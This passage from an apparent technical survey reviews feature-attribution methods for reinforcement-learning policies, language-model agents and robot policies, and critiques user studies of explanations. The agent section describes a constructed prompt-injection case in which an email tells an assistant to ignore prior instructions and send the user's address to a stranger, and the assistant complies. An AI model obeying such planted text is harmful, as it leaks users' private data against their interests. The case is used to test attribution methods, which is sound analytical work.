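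The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the input, that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to vary freely outside that neighbourhood. Ordinary ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, meet the last condition. Linear models don't, and attributions recover their local behaviour exactly.

The guarantee concerns the least favourable model, which training might never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at both tasks in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

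None of these experiments involved a policy, but a policy network that reads continuous sensors and outputs a brake force meets the conditions. An engineer can't infer from a sensor's positive score that the car would brake harder if the reading rose slightly, or from a zero score that the car ignores the sensor. Questions about the rest of the run are even harder to answer, because a slightly different action also changes the later inputs.

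The theorem doesn't rule out every use of these scores. SHAP values still correctly divide the difference between this action and the average action. The theorem also doesn't apply to the road sign from the earlier sections, because a sign with only two directions and two distances doesn't vary continuously. Nor does it apply to the conditional scores that Beechey and colleagues prefer, which aren't linear in the required sense because they can credit a feature that the network ignores. With a single feature, however, the conditional scores equal the ordinary SHAP values, so the two controllers above would still get the same score.

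Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing whether a network responds to any of a set of features by varying them and observing the output. For ten features, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect a response of more than 1% to a 5% change over 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the output never changes faster than the input. KernelSHAP makes about as many queries for ten features and 20 background rows. For a policy, these queries take little compute if the question concerns the next action, but each one requires a new run if it concerns the return.

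Policies nearly always have correlated features, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in the language Lean, that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If the car has two matching speed sensors, one training run may produce a network that relies on the first, and another run may produce one that relies on the second. A faithful ranking has to change between the two networks, a stable ranking that puts one sensor first has to be wrong about one network, and a ranking that declares a tie is incomplete. A faithful ranking is still possible for one finished controller, but the engineer should expect to redo it after every retraining.

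### A Pong agent that watches its opponent

A developer may hope that an attribution will expose a policy that has learned the wrong cue. The best-known test of this hope was unintended. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) trained agents for nine Atari games, including Pong, where the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames, the heights of the paddle and the ball had a correlation of 0.996, so an agent can place its own paddle well by watching the opponent's.

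Saliency maps of ordinary deep agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a competent player. But when Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible and let it keep playing, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play.

*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance also drops when the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. This answers the objection that hiding the opponent might confuse a network only because an empty side of the screen is an unfamiliar image. Agents can also play without the cue, since those that Delfosse and colleagues trained without any information about the opponent did well in both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent.

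The maps correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle, among other regions, but they didn't show that the agent depended on it to locate the ball, and viewers inferred a more sensible strategy. In another experiment, which *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) summarises, saliency maps did uncover an agent that relied on a hint planted in the image. A highlighted hint is suspicious in a way that a highlighted paddle isn't, because a good Pong player might well watch the opponent.

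Dillies and colleagues go too far in calling the Pong shortcut "undetectable", because Delfosse and colleagues detected it. They had built a second kind of agent that receives named objects and the distances between them, and had used VIPER to copy its policy into a decision tree. The tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This led them to try hiding the opponent, and the deep agents then failed in the same way.

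CoinRun presents a similar difficulty. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this behavior. On a training level, an attribution map that highlights the right-hand end would fit an agent that seeks the coin as well as one that runs to the end. Explaining the critic's value estimate could mislead further, because they found that the critic and the network that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

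In each of these games, the researchers had to separate the two cues in the environment before they could tell which one the agent followed. Software that automatically looks for such shortcuts has the same problem. Dillies and colleagues built a program called COMET that infers a game's rules from its memory and screen. For Pong, it produced the rule that the opponent's paddle moves at the speed of the ball, because that rule fits nearly every frame and is simpler than the real one. They propose letting the program change the ball's speed and check whether the paddle's movement changes.

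## Agents built on language models

An airline can build a customer-service agent around a language model, a network trained to continue text. The model receives the airline's rules, a list of tools and the customer's request. It writes either a reply or a tool call, such as the text `cancel_reservation` followed by a booking number. Ordinary software runs the call and appends the result to the text, and the model reads all of it again before writing its next action. Many agents also have a memory that outlasts the conversation. Some divide the work among modules, such as one that plans and one that acts.

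The airline agent is still a policy, but its input grows, whereas the braking car receives the same few features at every step. After twenty steps, the agent's input may contain forty messages. Its action is also text, so a single action can combine several decisions.

The growing text lets an attribution method score earlier steps. In the maze with the key, the observation at step 40 didn't show what the agent had done at step 3, whereas here the message from step 3 is still in the input. But later messages repeat what earlier ones contained. Suppose the rules forbid refunds on cheap tickets, and at step 5 the agent writes that this fare isn't refundable. If an engineer hides the rules from the input at step 12, the agent's note remains and a refusal is still likely, so the rules score close to zero. Measuring their full influence would mean rerunning the conversation without them, and the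 customer might then write something different.

### Features and outputs in a conversation

| Feature | Output | What the score can show |
|---|---|---|
| Word or phrase in the prompt | log-probability of the reply | which words made this reply likely |
| Message, memory entry or tool result | log-probability of a tool call | which earlier item made this call likely |
| Tool | similarity to the usual answer | which tool changes the answer |
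| Module, such as the planner | task success | where a better module would help |
| Line in the agent's instructions | task success | which instructions are worth keeping |

The log-probability is the closest equivalent to the action probability of a discrete policy. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. For an action $a$ made of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and a preceding text $c$,

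$$\log p(a \mid c) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(a_j \mid c, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

Summing log-probabilities over the whole action can hide which part of it a message affects. Suppose the customer's first message contains the booking number. Without that message, the probability that the agent calls `cancel_reservation` falls from 0.9 to 0.8, and the probability that it then writes the correct number falls from 0.99 to 0.001. The log-probability of the whole call drops by 7.0, of which 6.9 comes from the number. The message gets a very high score, although it had little effect on the decision to cancel.

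Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*. In their airline example, the decision to cancel rests on the airline's rules and the customer's confirmation, while the booking number comes from the customer's request. Their method therefore takes a question along with the action, such as which rule governed the action or where the booking number came from. It compares the actual action with an alternative that lacks only the part in question, much as one might contrast two actions of a game-playing agent.

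### Captum on long texts

Captum has supported language models since version 0.7. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang et al., 2023) describes how a user can define features as tokens, phrases, whole sentences or slots in a template. The default target is the text the model is most likely to write. If the user supplies a different text, Captum explains the log-probability of that text instead.

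Miglani and colleagues use the example of a prompt about a lawyer called Dave who lives in Palm Coast, Florida, followed by a list of hobbies. Compared with randomly chosen replacements, the city contributes $+1.08$ to "golfing" and $-0.88$ to "hiking". Deleting "Palm" alone would leave a town that doesn't exist, so they recommend replacing a city with another city and changing city and state together. An engineer could treat a tool result in the same way, for instance by swapping one weather report for another, but the score would then depend on which report the engineer picked.

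*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) extends LIME and SHAP to generated text in a similar way. It compares several scalarizers, its term for rules that turn text into a number. For long inputs, its method scores large units first, then smaller ones.

Explaining long inputs takes a lot of compute because methods that hide features rerun the model each time they hide something. Hiding one feature at a time takes one run per feature plus one for the original input. Scoring each message in a 40-message conversation takes 41 runs, but scoring each token in a 50,000-token input would take 50,001, each on about 50,000 tokens. Shapley sampling with 25 random orders would take about 25 times as many runs.

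Gradient methods need far fewer model runs. Liu and colleagues needed two forward passes and one backward pass per question for gradients, compared with 41 to 64 forward passes for methods that hide parts of the history. But gradients require access to the model's weights and a lot of memory. In *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the gradient method ran out of memory on the longer conversations with a 70-billion-parameter model.

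Qian, Wang and colleagues instead reveal the conversation one message at a time. If $C_1, \dots, C_i$ are the messages so far and $a$ is the action to explain, the score of message $i$ is

$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1})$$

This is a Shapley calculation with only one order, the one in which the messages arrived. It takes one run per message and never produces an impossible conversation. However, when a message repeats an earlier one, the earlier one gets almost all the credit. The method then scores each sentence in the highest-scoring messages by removing it and by showing it alone.

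In one of eight constructed cases, a user asks an assistant to read the latest email about a project. The email contains an instruction to ignore everything before it and send the user's address to a stranger, and the assistant complies. The method picks out the email and, within it, the malicious sentence. Across the eight cases, 94% of the time the method ranked first a sentence that all five annotators had marked, compared with 81% for removing sentences one at a time. Agreement with annotators is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness, and the responsible sentences were easy to identify in these cases.

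The same caution applies to Liu and colleagues' method, which doesn't use the agent's own model. Three small models read the log and rank its parts, and a language model settles disagreements. On conversations by agents running GPT-4.1, the system found the annotated source of an action 64.5% of the time. The best large model they asked directly, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 60.4%. In another test, some of the small models found sources better than the agent's own model did, even though they predicted its actions less well. The benchmark therefore seems to measure how well a method finds where information appears in the log, which is useful to an auditor but doesn't show what changed the agent's behaviour. Liu and colleagues also write that their chains don't establish causes inside the model.

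### Can an agent's components share credit?

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that SHAP can't work on an agent's components because perception, planning, reasoning and tool use form a chain in which each part needs the one before it. Without perception, for example, the planner has nothing to plan with. They write that most subsets of components are therefore either undefined or certain to fail, and that the components' effects multiply rather than add. They report no experiment to test this argument.

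The objection is weaker for subsets that are certain to fail, which cause no mathematical difficulty. If four parts are all indispensable, each gets a Shapley value of one quarter of the success rate, which is correct but doesn't help anyone decide which part to improve. Undefined subsets are a real obstacle, but a policy with a missing input is also undefined, and the remedy in both cases is to choose a rule for replacing what is missing.

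In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) replace each module with a weaker version instead of removing it. Their agent has modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, all run by a small model, Llama 3 8B, by default. They measure task success for all 16 ways of assigning either this model or a stronger one to the four modules. Every combination is a working agent. The table shows the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the stronger model, with Shapley values in percentage points.

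| Task | Success, all default | Success, all Claude | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system commands | 1.0% | 60.8% | 7.8 | 45.8 | 7.1 | −0.8 |
| Theorem proving | 5.5% | 85.3% | 1.2 | 5.7 | 66.0 | 6.9 |
| Mathematics | 18.0% | 83.4% | 3.8 | 13.1 | 44.2 | 4.2 |
| Robot cooperation (reward) | 8.9% | 92.6% | 11.4 | 38.8 | 31.9 | 1.7 |

The values differ a lot between tasks, which they couldn't if every module were indispensable. But the modules interact. In algebra, upgrading only the planner lowered success from 21.6% to 18.4%. Upgrading the planner and action module together raised it to 63.2%, and also upgrading the reasoning module raised it to 78.0%.

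Yang and colleagues also combined the highest-valued modules from nine models. The combination beat the best single model on four of seven tasks, matched it on two, and scored lower in mathematics (83.8% against 86.6%). The values are therefore a fair but imperfect guide to choosing modules.

They measure the benefit of upgrading a module, which depends on the model it started with. When Yang and colleagues repeated the robot task with GPT-3.5 as the default, 92% of the pairwise rankings between models stayed the same for reasoning, but only 58% did for reflection, where chance would give 50%. They report 85% overall, although the four modules average 77%.

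Tools fit the Shapley calculation more easily, because an agent can still run when a tool such as a calculator is removed. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) gives GPT-4o-mini different subsets of up to eight tools and measures how similar each answer is to the one it gives with all of them. Eight tools have 256 subsets, of which the method samples about 130. The scores were nearly the same across repeated runs on nine prompts, with a cosine similarity of 0.945. Removing the highest-scoring tool reduced the similarity of the answer by 0.67, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool. The expected tool scored highest on six of seven prompts when four irrelevant tools were added.

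Each of these easy prompts needed one obvious tool, so the log of tool calls would have given nearly the same result. A bigger problem is that the method measures similarity to the agent's usual answer rather than correctness, so a tool that gives the agent false stock prices would score as high as one that gives it true ones. Horovicz also notes that the method covers single prompts and ignores the order in which an agent calls its tools.

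Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) answer the objection about undefined subsets most directly in *What Is a Skill Worth?*, by never evaluating such subsets. They study skills, which are files of instructions, examples and scripts that an agent loads for a type of task. Deleting a script while keeping the line that calls it would test how the agent handles a broken file. Their program therefore maps the dependencies between parts and adds parts only in orders where every intermediate file makes sense.

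They first planted known effects in artificial skills. When two rules did the same job, removing either one changed nothing, so the leave-one-out method gave both a value of zero. The restricted Shapley values split the credit correctly. On real skills for four benchmarks, with an agent running GPT-5.5, the Shapley values summed to between 0.95 and 1.04 times the measured benefit of the whole skill, compared with between $-10$ and $+4.4$ times for the leave-one-out values.

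That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shapley values add up to the total by construction, even over restricted orders, so the sum mainly tests whether the sampled tasks were representative. Deleting the lowest-valued parts first is a better test, and the method kept performance higher than leave-one-out did, by a small but statistically clear margin. The researchers also had an editor use the scores to shorten the skills. The new versions kept 69% of the text on average, and success fell by 1.3 points. The researchers call this lossless, but success on the mathematics benchmark fell by 4.8 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 14.5 to a gain of 4.8.

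Each of these values requires running the agent. For a skill with 50 parts, tested with ten orders and 40 tasks, a full calculation would take 40,800 runs. Testing each order on eight tasks and stopping early reduces this to about 1,900, according to the researchers' formula.

*SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also scores the steps of such instructions, and reports that the steps' effects mostly add up instead of depending on one another. This contradicts the claim of strong complementarity for instructions but not for components, since an agent can usually work without one step of its instructions but never without its language model. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) avoids reruns. A language model infers from the log of one run which statements led to which, and the method computes Shapley-style values from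 those links, so the scores depend on how accurately the model identifies them.

### Fifty airline conversations

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) conclude that attribution can't reliably diagnose agents' failures and that reading the agents' logs works better. They first tested two classifiers that decide whether a job advertisement is for an IT position. They altered the advertisements slightly and measured how stable the ranking of important words stayed, on a scale where 1 means an identical order. Stability was 0.86 for a logistic regression on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network.

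Both numbers are for classifiers on the same task, and the drop from 0.86 to 0.61 came from changing the classifier. Chaduvula and colleagues give no corresponding figure for an agent's attributions, so the comparison can't show that attributions become less stable when a model acts as an agent.

Next, they examined an agent running o4-mini on 50 simulated airline requests, such as rebooking or cancelling a flight. GPT-5 checked each conversation log for six kinds of fault, without access to the outcome. The fault most clearly associated with failure was inconsistent state tracking, in which the agent's view of the situation no longer matches the facts. It was flagged 2.7 times as often in failed conversations (52.6%) as in successful ones (19.4%). The agent succeeded in 37.5% of the conversations with this flag and 73.5% of those without it.

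The figures show only that flags and failures occur together, although the paper's abstract says that the fault "reduces success probability by 49%". A difficult request could cause both the flag and the failure, and a judge may be quicker to find faults in a conversation it can see is going badly. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their method mostly supports conclusions about correlation.

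The counts are also small and slightly inconsistent. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, but another table in the paper lists 22 failures and 28 successes. For the first set of counts, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). Across six kinds of fault, the probability that at least one would show such a gap by chance is about 15%, if the faults are independent.

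In the second benchmark, an agent running GPT-4.1 looks up information on the web, and it succeeded in only two of 33 tasks. The judge flagged a wrong choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success, and the paper treats this fault as a decisive obstacle. But if the 15 flags had been assigned to the 33 runs at random, there would have been a 29% chance that neither success was flagged.

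Chaduvula and colleagues used SHAP only in their last experiment, where they applied it to a logistic regression trained to predict success in the airline conversations from the judge's six flags. The flags with the highest mean absolute SHAP values were acting in line with the request (0.47), state tracking (0.42) and correct use of tools (0.42). The tool-use score is easy to misread because an average of absolute values doesn't show whether a flag raises or lowers the predicted chance of success. The agent succeeded more often when the judge had flagged its tool use (70% against 57%).

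They conclude that SHAP can rank faults across many runs but can't locate the error in one. The six flags describe a whole conversation and carry no step numbers, so no explanation of the regression could identify a step. SHAP was applied only to the regression, not to the agent or the messages it read. The result shows that the flags omit the error's location, but the experiment didn't test whether attributions over the agent's own messages would find it.

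Liu and colleagues tested their gradient method on a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents. It found the exact step of the error in 24% of automatically generated cases and 16% of hand-built ones. The best method that had GPT-4o read the logs found it in 17% and 9%. Random guessing scored 19% and 4%, so neither approach helped much on the generated cases.

Both agents in the study run on models from April 2025, which are old by late 2026. Current agents complete far longer tasks, so the frequency of each fault has probably changed, but the objections to the inference don't depend on the model.

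### Robots that follow instructions

Some robot policies, called vision-language-action models, combine a language model with cameras. They take an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", images and joint positions as input, and output movements. These outputs are numbers, so the methods for continuous policies apply, but the inputs are of very different kinds.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) changes words in the instruction and uses gradients to estimate how much each layer passes the change on to the robot's movement. In two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, changing direction words had much larger effects than changing object names. In π0.5, even naming an object that wasn't in view had less effect than changing the verb. This suggests that the robot chooses what to grasp partly from what it sees, which would be hard to notice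 when the instruction matches the scene. *GRAF-VLA* (2026) develops another gradient-based attribution method for models that generate movements by flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into an action.

These methods explain the robot's next movement, whereas *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) explains whether the robot completes its task. Kim and Park take a successful run in simulation and divide it into phases where the movement changes, such as reaching and lifting. Each feature is one kind of input during one phase, for example the camera image while reaching. To hide a feature, they replace the image with an average image, the joint readings with average readings, or the instruction with an empty text. They then run the robot again from the start, so a bad movement changes what the robot observes afterwards. TimeSHAP would not capture these later changes because it replays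 recorded inputs.

They sample 128 orders for each task. With three phases and three kinds of input, that means 1,280 runs, which is feasible in simulation but hardly on a real robot. The average image also has a usual drawback of placeholders: no camera would record it.

In 25 of 30 tasks, the most important input changed from one phase to another. A single score for "camera" or "instruction" over the whole run would have hidden this. Kim and Park's scores also identified the inputs needed for success better than a method that measures only the change in the immediate action. When they hid an early input, later inputs that carried overlapping information became about 3.3 times as valuable. In some cases a later input let the arm complete the task without returning to its original path.

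## Whether attributions help people understand an agent

An attribution can be faithful and still be useless to the person looking at it. Researchers test this with people, usually by showing one group an agent with explanations and another the same agent without them. In the experiments on feature attribution below, most participants were students or paid online workers, the agents played games, and the attributions were saliency maps. No participant saw LIME or SHAP scores, so the results may not apply to a bar chart of named features such as speed and gap.

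### How researchers measure understanding

A researcher could test in several ways whether passengers understand the braking car.

| Task | Question for a passenger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Will the car brake now? | Passengers can answer from their own driving experience |
| Describe the strategy | What does the car react to? | Someone has to grade the answers |
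| Identify the goal | Is the car trying to save energy or time? | A correct answer doesn't explain any single decision |
| Choose an agent | Which of these two cars would you ride in? | The choice also requires knowledge of driving |
| Find a fault | Why did the car fail to stop? | Researchers usually plant the fault themselves |
| Give a rating | How well do you understand the car, and do you trust it? | People can be wrong about what they understand |

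Ratings are the easiest measure of understanding to collect. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) sums up the assumption behind them as "If enough people feel that they understand, then they do."

Experiments with agents contradict this assumption. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) asked 100 people to work out an agent's goal from four kinds of explanation. For every kind, people's ratings of how easy the task was and how well they understood the explanation did not correlate with how often they were right. When the explanation was a plain statement of the agent's next action, the more confident people felt, the less often they were right.

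*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar mismatch. People who saw no explanations were significantly more satisfied than people who saw one type of altered game image, although the second group scored higher on average in a test about the agents' strategies. Trust ratings have a further weakness, because more trust is an improvement only if it is warranted.

### A planted hint in Breakout

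The clearest success for saliency maps comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained two agents to imitate an expert Breakout player. For one agent, a few pixels at the top of the screen showed the expert's move. For the other, those pixels were random, so it had to learn from the game itself. Both agents scored at least as well as a typical human, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play.

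Thirty-one students then watched videos of both agents and said which one they thought had the more robust strategy. Afterwards, they watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again. The maps came from the blurring method for Atari described earlier.

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that learned from the game | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent that used the hint | 48.4% | 25.8% |
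| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

After the students saw the maps, the number who chose the sound agent rose from 11 to 18. Before seeing them, 68% thought that the hint-reading agent mainly used the ball, but afterwards 68% named the hint pixels.

There was no control group, and everyone saw the plain videos first, so some students may have changed their answers only because someone asked them again. But students who switched generally explained that they had seen the agent attend to "the green dots", which suggests that the maps caused most of the change. The task suited the maps unusually well, since the hint, unlike the opponent's paddle in Pong, has no role in the game. Even so, 13 of the 31 students did not pick the sound agent.

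Puri and colleagues found a related benefit in chess, where players solved more puzzles with SARFA maps than without them. The maps highlight the pieces that matter for the engine's move, so they hint at the solution. This is good evidence that SARFA finds relevant pieces, but a player can use the hints without learning anything about how the engine chooses its moves.

### Predicting the next move

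Maps have been less helpful when people have to predict what an agent will do. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, tested 40 people on Pacman. To make their maps, the researchers occluded one object at a time and shaded it according to whether it made the chosen move look better or worse.

Participants first watched a five-second clip in each trial and judged whether a set of three maps came from that clip. They were right in 61.0% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. The maps therefore contain enough information for people to recognise a scene, though not reliably.

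In the prediction task, each clip stopped just before Pacman made an important move. Half of the participants then saw three screenshots from the end of the clip, and the other half saw the corresponding maps. The screenshot group predicted 56.5% of the moves and the map group 58.0%, a difference well within what chance could produce. But the map group couldn't see the walls or tell what the objects were in those last frames, so the experiment doesn't show what maps would add to an ordinary view of the game.

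The results also differed greatly between scenes. In one scene, Pacman could turn left toward a cherry or carry on down toward some pellets. It carried on down, as 60% of the people with maps predicted, while 75% of those with screenshots expected it to go for the cherry. Maps led to better predictions in two of the ten scenes, and screenshots did in one.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, found the same dependence on the situation in a larger experiment. They recruited 124 people who had never taken an AI course and built a simple strategy game in which the agent repeatedly chooses which of four objects to attack. Participants predicted each of 14 choices. After each prediction they saw what the agent did, together with one of four displays:

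- no explanation
- saliency maps
- reward bars, which show how many points of each type the agent expects from each action, such as points for damaging an enemy fort
- both maps and bars

No display was best for every decision, and people's predictions did not improve as they saw more explanations. At three of the 14 decisions, people with no explanation made the best predictions and people with both maps and bars made the worst. At one of these three, the agent followed the simple rule of attacking the enemy with the lowest health. People without explanations applied that rule, while some of those with both displays tried to account for everything they had seen. At other decisions, the agent did something few people expected, such as attacking an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, and no group did better than guessing.

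### Describing a strategy

At the end of the session, Anderson and colleagues asked participants to describe how the agent made its decisions, and graded the descriptions. People who had seen both maps and bars scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005). People who had seen only maps or only bars did not score significantly higher than people who had seen neither.

Anderson and his co-authors report no test of both displays against bars alone, so we can't conclude that the maps made the difference. When they pooled the groups, people who had seen bars did significantly better than people who hadn't (p = 0.012). The corresponding result for maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

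The descriptions also suggest that people learned different things from the two displays. The agent had learned to expect penalties for attacking its own side even when it was attacking enemies. Only eight people noticed this fault, and all eight had seen the reward bars. Fifteen people noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen the maps. About half of all participants had seen maps, so ten or more of the fifteen would have seen them by chance about 15% of the time.

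Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, compared saliency maps with a careful choice of which moments to show. They trained three Pacman agents with different rewards. One was rewarded only for power pills, one received an extra penalty when ghosts caught it, and one received the ordinary game points. Each of 133 online participants watched short video summaries of all three agents.

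Half of the participants saw five random moments from each agent's play. The other half saw five moments chosen by the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV algorithm, which selects varied situations where the best action has a much higher Q-value than the second best. Within each half, some people also saw saliency maps as a green overlay on the video. Participants then selected the objects they thought mattered most to each agent. The table shows their mean scores, which could be negative because participants lost points for wrong selections.

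| Moments shown | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 0.73 |
| Chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.50 | 2.55 |

Choosing the moments well helped significantly, both with and without maps, but adding maps did not. Maps may even have done harm when the moments were random. The one-sided test for an improvement gave a p-value of 0.965, so a test for a decline would have given about 0.035. But Huber and colleagues had not planned such a test, and there was no decline when the algorithm chose the moments.

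The maps had some value when people described the strategies in their own words. Among people shown well-chosen moments, the average score for these descriptions was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.088). The gain came mainly from people who noticed that the agents focused mainly on Pacman's immediate surroundings.

### Guessing what an agent wants

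Towers and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of feature attribution with other kinds of explanation. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw a scene with an explanation of one agent's decision and chose which of the four goals the agent had. Each of the 100 participants answered four questions for each kind of explanation.

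| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did after a similar scene in training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Statement of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

With about 400 answers for each explanation, the result for SARFA is too close to 25% to distinguish from guessing. The chart of expected rewards did better mainly because of the agent that tried to lose a life. It was the only one that expected negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus sign. Their answers for the other three goals were close to chance.

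For every goal, the most popular answer among people shown SARFA maps was wrong. Towers and his co-authors take this as a sign that people and the network disagree about which features matter for a goal. They may be right, but this is weak evidence. If people had guessed uniformly at random among four answers, the most popular one would have been wrong for all four goals about a third of the time ($0.75^4 \approx 0.32$).

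Even a perfectly faithful map might fail this test. An agent that eats dots and one that tries to survive may both turn left because of the same ghost, so a map of that decision can't be used to tell them apart. The video had a large advantage because it showed more of the agent's behaviour, and people can see a goal by watching behaviour over time. The experiment did not include an ordinary clip of the agent playing from the scene in question, so it is unclear whether the training video worked as an explanation or whether people just needed to watch the agent for longer.

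### Explanations of other kinds

Several other kinds of explanation have done better than no explanation, but the experiments behind them did not include saliency maps or attribution scores.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) tested causal explanations of an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. The researchers draw a graph of which quantities in the game affect which others, and software learns how strong those effects are while the agent trains. The software can then explain, for example, that the agent didn't build barracks because it needed more supply depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

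The researchers divided 120 people equally among four conditions and asked each person to predict the agent's next action in eight clips. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detail | 10.20 |
| "Relevant variable" | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

People given the simpler causal explanations did significantly better than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) and those given "relevant variable" explanations (p = 0.034). The latter two groups scored about the same, and did little better than someone who answers "I don't know" every time.

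This is the experiment's closest comparison with feature attribution, but the two kinds of explanation differ considerably. A "relevant variable" explanation names a quantity that an action is likely to increase, whereas an attribution scores how much each input contributed to the action. The experiment suggests that people gain little from the name of a variable unless they also learn how the variable connects to the agent's goal. Better predictions did not lead to significantly higher trust, or to higher ratings of how well people understood the explanations.

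Huber and colleagues' 2023 experiment tested a new method for making counterfactual images, which show how a scene would have to change for the agent to act differently. If Pacman takes a detour, for example, the image might show the same maze without a ghost, along with the shorter route the agent would then take. Participants saw five scenes for each of three Pacman agents and identified the object that mattered most to each agent. They averaged 1.65 correct answers out of 3 with the new method's images, 1.18 with images from an older method, and 0.80 without explanations.

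Part of the gain may come from how the researchers excluded participants. They recruited 30 people per condition and dropped those who gave nonsensical answers, rushed, or never looked at the counterfactual images. Only people in the image groups could fail the last check. All 30 people without explanations stayed in, but only 23 of those with the new images did, so those 23 may have been more attentive on average.

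The images were also often wrong about the three Pacman agents, producing the intended action in only 46% to 59% of test cases. People can evidently learn something true about a strategy from explanations that are often unfaithful, perhaps because the images still tend to change the right objects. But the images did not help people choose which agent would survive longer or score more points. This task is harder because a cautious agent may survive longer but miss the large rewards for eating ghosts.

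Huber and colleagues also compare their counterfactual images with the saliency maps from 2021. They report that people scored 50% of the maximum with the images and 37% with the maps, and cite 60% for an experiment with reward decomposition, the technique behind reward bars. These figures come from separate experiments with different participants and scoring rules, so they don't show that counterfactual images are better than maps.

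Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, report that generated images greatly improved people's ability to find the cause of an agent's failure. The agents make coffee in a simulated kitchen, and a network generates an image of the scene that an agent would have needed to see to take the right action. In each of four scenarios, the researchers moved, blocked or removed an object, and the agent failed. Seventy people tried to identify the change from 16 combinations of an object and an event. Those who saw the generated images were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for those who saw only the video and snapshots.

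The drawings nearly reveal the answer, because a person can compare the expected kitchen with the actual one. That is a sensible way to explain this type of failure, but it depends on how well the network can draw what the agent expected. These agents were deliberately trained only in kitchens that never changed, so their expectations were unusually clear. Participants who saw the drawings also reported more trust. It is doubtful that this is desirable, since they had just watched agents fail four times.

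### Reading a decision tree

Qian and colleagues, whose ReShap method fits simple copies to a policy, tested whether people can follow one of those copies. They gave 50 people a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and asked which action it would choose in each of four game states. They measured accuracy and response time, and afterwards asked how much people trusted the tree.

The experiment concerns a readable copy of the agent and does not test SHAP scores, which participants didn't need for the task. It has no comparison group, and Qian and colleagues chart the results without stating an overall accuracy or testing it against chance. Their conclusion that ReShap preserves "human comprehensibility and trust" therefore has little support. They also describe the experiment inconsistently. In the methods section, they say that people compared clips of the original agent and the copy, but in the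 section on the experiment they mention only a rating of the tree.

The questions don't seem to match the published tree either. They list values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, whereas the paper's worked example follows the tree through features 13, 7 and 11, with values below 12. Even if the numbers matched, a correct answer would show only that a person can compare numbers with thresholds.

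### When a map helps

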